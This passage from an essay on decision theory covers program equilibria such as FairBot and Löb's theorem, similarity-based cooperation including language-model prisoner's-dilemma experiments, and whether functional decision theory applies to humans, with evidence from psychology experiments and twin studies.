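A program can instead simulate its opponent and do whatever it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice. With ε at 1%, this takes 100 programs on average. Against someone who submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 1% of the time, so the defector averages $11,000. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows, however, that programs of this type can't produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem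 unless they share a source of random numbers.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof, in a standard system of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

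Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them either guessed that both would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The proof that they cooperate uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *P*, if arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P* itself.

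Barasz and colleagues treat the two programs as separate implementations, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, to show that they don't need to share code. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The symbol □ means "it is provable that".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so □*A* → *B*. Likewise, □*B* → *A*.
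2. So if both statements are provable, both are true: (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" provides a proof of each: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Putting these together, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). Arithmetic can prove this, because it follows from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

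The surprising step in the argument is Löb's theorem. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence *S*, equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *S* is provable. Then arithmetic can prove both *S* and the fact that *S* is provable, and therefore *P*. By the theorem's assumption, *P* is then true. So if *S* is provable, *P* is true. This is what *S* states, so we have proved *S*. It follows that *S* is provable and that *P* is true.

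The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. If each one defected when it found a proof that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, the same five steps would show that both defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to argue that a pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. A player who switches to a defecting program gains nothing, because her opponent's FairBot won't find a proof that she cooperates, so it will defect too.

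FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other languages, and even with some that search for proofs in a different logical system. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when defecting would earn it an extra $1,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may assume that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and an inconsistent arithmetic would prove everything.

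The table shows what an agent wins with different programs against each of these opponents.

| Agent's program | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Exact copy of the opponent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Copy with an added comment | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

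We can read δ from the table, with "the opponent cooperates" in place of "box B is full". Against CliqueBot, δ is 1 for an exact copy compared with a program that always defects, but 0 for a program that always cooperates compared with the same defector. CliqueBot responds to the agent's text rather than its choice, like the predictor who rewards alphabetical order. Against FairBot, δ is 1 in both comparisons. PrudentBot is an intermediate case because it also responds to what the agent would do in a different game.

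FairBot doesn't respond perfectly to the agent's choice either, since it needs a proof that the agent cooperates. We can define an agent that cooperates exactly when arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent cooperates. But Gödel showed that consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot finds no proof and defects.

Two programs that compute the same function can still be treated differently. Barasz and colleagues describe another program, JustBot, which cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates with exactly the same opponents, so the two programs compute the same function. But an opponent could recognise FairBot's text, cooperate with it, and defect against everyone else. FairBot would win $1,000,000 against this opponent and JustBot would win nothing. The opponent's behaviour therefore depends on the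 program's code rather than its function, as in the mind police example.

### Programs with limited time

Barasz and colleagues proved their results for idealised agents that can search proofs of any length. They expected similar results to hold for real programs, and Critch worked these out in detail. A bounded FairBot searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. When *k* is too small, two bounded FairBots defect against each other.

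Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose arithmetic can prove that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold, provided *f* grows fast enough. Roughly, *f* must grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, because writing down *k* takes about that many characters.

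The result extends to any two programs that Critch calls fair, meaning that each cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The programs can have different code and different limits on proof length, as long as both limits are large enough and each program raises its limit when its opponent's code is longer. The theorem doesn't make the method practical, because it guarantees that a large enough limit exists without giving a useful figure for it. Barasz and colleagues also warned that even the bounded searches might take intractably long, and they assumed that players exchange their code with perfect reliability. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

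### Whether reading code is ordinary causation

Once programs read each other, each choice has two causes:

code A → choice A ← code B

code B → choice B ← code A

The two programs' choices are linked because both depend on the same two pieces of code, not because one causes the other. A designer can therefore cause B to choose differently by changing program A before B reads it, so a CDT designer facing FairBot will submit a program that cooperates with it. If she changes program A after B has read it, δ is zero.

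Critch thinks that FairBots still pose a challenge to CDT. If two of them run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, each has already read the other's code and proved that the other will cooperate. What one prints has no effect on the other, so CDT seems to imply that it should print "defect" and collect the extra payoff. Critch argues that this outcome is logically impossible, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

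No *program* can achieve that outcome, but a causal decision theorist treats printing as an intervention, just as in Newcomb's problem. So the fact that the programs read each other's code doesn't settle what is rational at the moment of printing.

FairBot raises the same problem for the same-function definition as the predictor who proves what a program will return without running it. FairBot and PrudentBot compute different functions, since only FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Yet whether each cooperates depends on the other's code. Casper's test handles the pair more easily because each program reads the other's code.

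### Seeing only how similar the players are

Agents rarely get to read each other's code in full. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study players who learn only a single number measuring how different their policies are. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and her opponent gets 0.

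If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers hers to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so she cooperates only if her random number is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Her opponent, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates 90% of the time. Defecting adds 1 to her payoff whatever her opponent does, so defecting 20% of the time gains her 0.2. But her opponent's cooperation is worth 3 to her, so losing 10% of it lowers her payoff by 0.3. She averages 2.9 instead of 3, so she has no reason to lower her threshold.

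Here the link passes Casper's test by ordinary causation, because changing one policy changes the reported difference, and the other policy responds to it. The response is only half as large as the original change, but with these payoffs anything above a third is enough. The players don't need to agree on what similarity is, as long as they know how the number is calculated. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with a suitable measure of difference, similarity can support as wide a range of outcomes as full access to code. Some of these measures are very odd, and may count two different policies as alike but two copies of the same policy as different. If the measure treats both players equally and never rates a policy as closer to another policy than to its own copy, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game gives both players the same payoff, under some further conditions.

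They also trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. When the networks trained against each other from a random start, the pairs generally ended up defecting. In another version, each network first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks became less cooperative once they started training against each other, so the result is stronger evidence that cooperation can be learned than that it is stable.

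Oesterheld and colleagues take the viewpoint of the people who design the policies, because a designer is in an ordinary strategic situation and this avoids the philosophical dispute about what the agent should do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put the agent's question to nine language models by telling each one how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asking it to play one prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but one almost always defected. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect.

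Kundu and colleagues describe the models that cooperate using a similarity *b*, the probability that the other player makes the same change of strategy as the agent. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the only equilibrium based on this similarity when *b* is above 1/2. With the million-dollar payoffs used here, the condition would be *b* > 0.001, the same threshold as for δ. But *b* and δ can differ. If the similarity score only describes how the players answered other questions, a designer can change what the agent does in the game without changing those answers. The other player's choice then stays the same, so δ is zero. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score.

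The models were also poor at judging which scores mattered. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. A score based on coin tosses is no evidence about what the other player will do, so it gives an agent no reason to cooperate, even under EDT. Two copies of a model that made this mistake would still both cooperate and do well, but only because they were copies.

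## Human beings, who do not choose their own source code

Rohin Shah's reservation about Casper's test was that FDT should also apply to people, who don't control their source code. If a prediction depends on a person only to the extent that her choice of code could affect it, and she has no such choice, then it seems that no prediction depends on her. She should then take both boxes, whatever the predictor knows about her.

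How serious this is depends on what the test requires. It might require a real power to install different code. Casper's wording, "my choice of what source code A runs", suggests this reading, which suits an engineer with a robot. Or the test might require only a well-defined supposition that the person's way of deciding had been different, from which we work out whether the prediction would have been different too. We can do this without being able to change how the person decides. Similarly, the tides depend on the moon because they would be lower if the moon were further away, even though nobody can move it.

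If a supposition is enough, most of Shah's objection disappears. The objection also applies to most of the robots in the earlier cases, which didn't choose their programs either. But the supposition is harder to specify for a person, who has no designer or written program. A programmer could have written one line of a robot's code differently. For a woman to make decisions differently, she would probably need to have had different genes, a different childhood or different recent experiences, any of which could also have changed her face, her health and her friends.

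### Learning new habits

Casper replied to Shah that people can install new habits and ways of thinking. He accepted that it is technically difficult to say when FDT applies to people, but he didn't think the difficulty was philosophical. In effect, he was claiming that people have some of the power that the demanding reading requires. He is right that they have some of this power, since people train themselves to keep promises or to stay calm in negotiations.

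Suppose a predictor will interview a woman next month and then decide whether to fill box B. She could first take a course that teaches people to one-box. Say the course raises the share of people who one-box from 30% to 80%, and the share for whom the predictor fills the box from 50% to 60%. Her chance of a full box then rises by ten percentage points, which is worth $100,000. She also becomes 50 percentage points more likely to give up the extra $1,000, which costs her $500 on average. Her expected gain is $99,500. A causal decision theorist would recommend the course, because taking it affects the prediction.

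After the interview, the same course would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. So Casper's reply works only for early changes, which causal decision theorists never objected to. It doesn't help someone who first hears about the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, and FDT is supposed to apply to her too.

A commenter on Casper's post raised a different problem. If a person chooses her code, she must do so by running earlier code, which she must have chosen by running still earlier code. In a human being this regress soon ends at the way of deciding that her genes and upbringing gave her, which she didn't choose. If it makes her scornful of self-improvement, she will never take the course. Telling her that she ought to be running different code may be a correct evaluation, but it's a bit like telling her that she ought to be taller, because she can't use it as advice.

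Another commenter went further and called it meaningless to ask which box a predictable agent should choose, arguing that the predictor already knows the answer, so the only consistent question is what the prediction was. This seems too strong. A chess program's code and the position on the board determine its next move, but the program still has to search for that move. A person's brain likewise reaches a choice partly by deliberating, and the arguments she hears are among the inputs. Advice can therefore affect what a perfectly predictable person chooses, as long as the predictor took account of the advice she would get.

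### Choosing what the code does

One reply to the regress is that a person never chooses her code, only what sort of code it turns out to be, meaning how it behaves and what others can predict about it. That choice requires no power over her brain beyond ordinary deliberation.

The commenter who suggested this borrowed an idea from the theory of programming languages, which a program for factorials illustrates. The program has two rules: 0! is 1, and *n*! is *n* times (*n* − 1)!. The table of results starts empty, and each pass adds whatever the rules give from the entries already there. The first pass gives 0! = 1, the second adds 1! = 1, and the third adds 2! = 2. The rules stay the same while the table fills. The complete table, which another pass would leave unchanged, is the program's behaviour, and computer scientists call it the least fixed point. A person's decision is also an entry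 that her code fills in, and a predictor who analyses the code correctly will arrive at the same entry.

This resembles Yudkowsky's account of the raised hand, and it bears on the earlier argument about twins. In one version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that "you have control over your algorithm". In another, they claim only that you control its *output*. The weaker claim is much easier to believe about a human being.

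But the rules allow only one way to fill in the table. They could not have made 3! equal 7, and if a woman's code leads her to one-box, it could not have produced "two boxes" on the same input. To compare her options, she still has to work out what would have followed if it had. So the reply explains how someone with no power over her code can settle what it does, but it doesn't remove the counterpossible.

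### Different code and a different past

Jessica Taylor's policy-dependent source code avoids the counterpossible by varying the code, and the past that produced it, along with the act. This doesn't require that a person be able to change her code, because in each scenario she has whatever code would have produced the act. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* accepts the odd consequence that if an agent can inspect her own code, what she finds there depends on everything she would ever do, including what she does after looking. This is odd because we normally assume that what an agent sees can depend on her earlier acts but not on her later ones.

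Taylor concedes that this doesn't determine which alternative code to imagine. One commenter proposed making the smallest possible edit to the actual program, so that it returns the other act in this one situation only. Taylor accepted that as one version of the idea. It works well for a robot whose predictor reads its whole program, since she will notice the edit, but badly for people, because human predictors mostly judge general character.

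Imagine an interviewer who fills box B unless the candidate's eyes light up when he mentions money. A woman exactly like the real candidate, except that she will take both boxes on this one occasion, reacts to the money just as the real candidate does, so the interviewer makes the same prediction and δ is zero. If we instead imagine a woman who takes both boxes because she grew up greedier, her eyes might well light up, in which case δ is above zero. How much of the candidate we imagine changing therefore determines whether the prediction counts as depending on her choice, and neither Taylor's proposal nor Casper's test specifies how much to change.

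Larger changes raise the problem of strange pasts again. Taylor expects the differences to trace back through the agent's makers to different random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics. Abram Demski thought this could lead an agent badly astray, and extended the earlier example of going left for 10 or right for 5. The agent considers versions of itself with built-in exceptions. The *N*th version goes right once it has taken at least *N* turns and has gone right on at most 1/*N* of them.

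Demski supposes that such odd programs come from odd worlds whose rewards vary widely, and that about one in ten of these worlds is far better than the real one. The agent can therefore expect to find an exception that belongs to one of these better worlds by roughly the tenth version. It then goes right whenever its share of right turns drops to a tenth, because only an agent in that world would do so. Its average reward falls from 10 to 9.5 and stays there. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, but the worry seems sound, because the agent is giving up real rewards for signs that it is a luckier agent.

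Taylor replied by comparing the case to the smoking lesion. The more exceptional choices an agent makes, the more evidence it has that it came from a process that builds agents with complicated goals. She expected her approach to have "a lot in common with EDT".

### Is this just evidential decision theory?

Commenters on Casper's post reached the same point differently. One suggested that people do choose their code in a modest sense, because if you pick A, your code will have been the kind that picks A. Another replied that this is true of any choice by a predictable being, and that EDT already handles it well. A third pointed out that the theories disagree in MacAskill's Bomb case, where EDT recommends the right box to an agent who can see the bomb and FDT recommends the left. They disagree because FDT judges a policy without first taking the sight of the bomb into account. An EDT agent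 who had to choose a policy in advance would also take the left box, so the example doesn't show whether supposing different code differs from learning about one's code.

In the smoking lesion problem, learning that you have a certain code differs from being given it. With the earlier figures, a woman who *learns* that her code makes her smoke has only a 1% chance of escaping cancer, but if someone *gave* her such code, her chance would still be 50%. "Suppose my code is a smoker's" could mean either of these.

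Taylor drew the same distinction with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have" is a claim about a conspiracy. People who reason that a good act would show they have good code are using the first kind of conditional, so they are following EDT whether or not they mention source code. They can avoid this by using the second kind, but then they must decide how much of the past to hold fixed.

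### Cold water and votes

People sometimes choose acts for what they indicate. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) ran an experiment that is close to a real smoking lesion problem. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Between the two tests, some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others were told that such people tolerate it worse. On the second test, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they associated with a long life.

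Enduring cold water for longer doesn't make anyone live longer, so the students were managing the news. The result doesn't show that they endorsed EDT, or even that they knew what they were doing. The paper's subtitle mentions self-deception, and somebody could easily shift her tolerance without admitting it to herself.

In their other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine an election's margin of victory. Under one theory, a student who voted could imagine that she was inducing like-minded people to vote too. Under the other, her vote was no sign of the outcome. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote after reading the one that made voting a good sign.

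The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose victory is worth $5,000 to a voter, going to the polls costs her $20, and each additional vote raises her party's chance of winning by 1 in 10,000. Her own vote is then worth 50 cents. If she counts 500 like-minded people as deciding along with her, it is worth $250. Quattrone and Tversky call this second way of counting the voter's illusion. A defender of FDT could answer that it isn't an illusion if the 500 really do decide by the same reasoning. But the experiment measured only what students believed about their votes and said they would do, so it provides no evidence that anyone else's turnout rose or fell with theirs.

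### Cooperating with an unknown opponent

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky looked for similar reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know what the other player had done. Many people would thus defect if they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperate if they didn't. In a version of Newcomb's problem, 65% of participants took only one box.

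Shafir and Tversky treat both results as failures to think through the possibilities one at a time. They appeal to the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would choose an act if an event happened, and also if it didn't, should choose it without knowing whether it happened. Two-boxers rely on the same principle when they argue that taking both boxes is better whether or not box B is full.

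But the principle is safe only if the event doesn't depend on the act. A student who argues that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she will be happier for not having studied, has misused it. So whether these participants made a mistake depends on whether they were right to treat the other player's hidden move as independent of their own. They were playing against other people, about whom they knew little, and a causal decision theorist would say they were obviously right.

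Joachim Krueger and colleagues offer another explanation in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012). Under their social projection hypothesis, people cooperate to the extent that they expect others to respond to the situation as they do themselves. That would account for the pattern above, since a player who already knows the other's move doesn't need to predict it by projection. Krueger and colleagues observe that researchers had seldom tested the rival explanations of cooperation against one another, and introduce a modified prisoner's dilemma to do so.

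Projection can be sound reasoning about evidence. Suppose a woman has no idea how common cooperation is and regards every proportion from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her own choice then gives her a sample of one. By Laplace's rule of succession, if *s* people out of *n* have cooperated, the chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). She should therefore put a stranger's chance of cooperating at 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. Her own choice becomes less informative as she observes more people's choices. The table assumes that half of the others she has observed cooperated.

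| Other people she has seen choose | Chance a stranger cooperates, if she does | Chance a stranger cooperates, if she defects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.333 |
| 8 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.091 |
| 98 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.0099 |
| 998 | 50.05% | 49.95% | 0.000999 |

With the million-dollar payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating when the difference is above 0.001, so a woman who has watched 98 people should cooperate, but one who has watched 998 should defect. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simplest game, where mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1, the difference must exceed a third. Even a woman who has watched nobody only just fails to meet that threshold.

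This correlation is a strange basis for a choice because it exists only through her ignorance about other people, and reading a good survey would remove most of it. If a teacher persuaded her to cooperate, no stranger would become more likely to cooperate, so δ is zero in every row. Under the same-function definition, the answer depends on whether the strangers decide as she does, which she can't learn from the proportion who cooperate. Krueger and colleagues' title is still right in one respect, because if everyone projects and cooperates as a result, everyone gets 3 instead of 1.

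### Identical and fraternal twins

Twins are the obvious place to look for a closer match. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged about 11 to 83, play a prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, and Segal and Hershberger expected closer relatives to cooperate more. The type of twin was associated with how often players cooperated and how steadily they kept it up, and *Social development of twins* reports that the identical twins cooperated more.

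The cooperation between twins that Segal and Hershberger observed is not clear evidence that people behave as FDT recommends in the psychological twin thought experiment. The study followed cooperation over time, so players could reward and punish each other's earlier moves. The twins also knew and presumably loved each other. In Oesterheld and colleagues' game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, whatever the other does. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for a player who cares more than a third as much about her twin's winnings as about her own, and also for a selfish player who thinks that δ, the dependence between their choices, is above a third. Because the threshold is the same, a cooperation rate cannot distinguish affection from dependence.

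Segal and Hershberger examined whether closeness or similar IQs might explain the effect. But their evolutionary theory was about kinship, and it doesn't require either twin to think about how the other decides.

Greater similarity doesn't always lead to more cooperation. *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* describes a marble-pulling game for twins aged 7 to 9. When the twins had to take turns winning marbles, fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both children, identical twins competed markedly more, fighting over which end of the apparatus to use. Two children with the same preferences may well want the same end, and making the same choice then leads to conflict.

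A coordination task measures matching more directly. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 "virtual" pairs, who are unrelated siblings of the same age. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions individually and were then asked to coordinate with their sibling without discussing it. Identical twins agreed significantly more than the other groups. A child can't predict a sibling's answer from affection alone, so this is better evidence that identical twins think alike, though they may also know each other better.

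Other researchers compare how twins treat third parties. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. For *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007) recruited twins from a Swedish registry to play for real money. According to Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*, 324 pairs took part, and an identical twin's behaviour helped to predict the other twin's, but a fraternal twin's did not. Wallace and colleagues attributed more than 40% of the variation in rejections to genes.

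If people split evenly between two options, a correlation of 0.4 between twins would mean that they made the same choice in 70% of cases. That is far below the match rate of an exact copy, but it would justify cooperating in both of the games above if it held in the prisoner's dilemma and if the correlation counted.

### Changing one twin

These studies do not show whether the correlation should count as dependence. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* explains the usual twin design. Identical and fraternal pairs both share a home, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers infer that genes are responsible. If twins of both types closely resemble each other, the home probably matters too. Differences within a pair reflect separate experiences or measurement error. The design separates the causes of an existing resemblance,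 but it cannot show what one twin would do if something changed how the other decides.

To find out, an experimenter could pick one twin at random from each of several hundred identical pairs and toss a coin to decide whether that twin took a course teaching cooperation in single games or one teaching defection. The other twin would hear nothing about it, and the two would then play once without meeting. The experimenter would compare the *untaught* twins in the two groups, and it would be very surprising if they differed. The twins' choices might have had a correlation of 0.4 before the course, but δ would be zero.

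Supporters of FDT can fairly reply that the link broke because the course gave the taught twin a different function. They are asking what would happen if a function the twins still shared had returned something else. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* adds that two people don't need to share a whole mind to cooperate in a single game. They only need to run the same decision algorithm, and the notes maintain that people find such partial matches in real life.

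A high rate of matching choices wouldn't show that twins compute the same function, because one may cooperate out of love and the other after a calculation. Better evidence would come from giving both twins the same unfamiliar argument in separate rooms. Suppose an argument persuades 30% of people to change their choice. If twins responded independently, both would change in 9% of pairs. If their responses had a correlation of 0.4, both would change in about 17%. If they shared whatever part of the mind evaluates such arguments, both would change in 30%, and neither would change alone. Passing this test with dozens of different arguments would be good evidence that the twins compute the same function, at least for choices of that kind. The claim that both outputs would change if the function had returned something else would still depend on FDT.

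Casper's test is more useful when people can observe each other, because an experiment could then measure δ. For example, an experimenter could randomly assign people to the one-boxing course or to no course, as in the earlier trials with robots, and then have them meet the interviewer who fills box B. With the figures above, the course increases the share of full boxes by 10 percentage points and the share of one-boxers by 50 points. If the course influences the interviewer only by changing how people decide, δ is 10/50, or 0.2. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference in full boxes.

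That "only" is a large assumption, because a course might also teach people to smile and sit up straight. The experimenter could add a third group that practised smiling and posture but learned nothing about boxes. If the interviewer also filled more boxes for this group, at least part of the 10 points would be due to these habits, which a two-boxer could learn just as easily.
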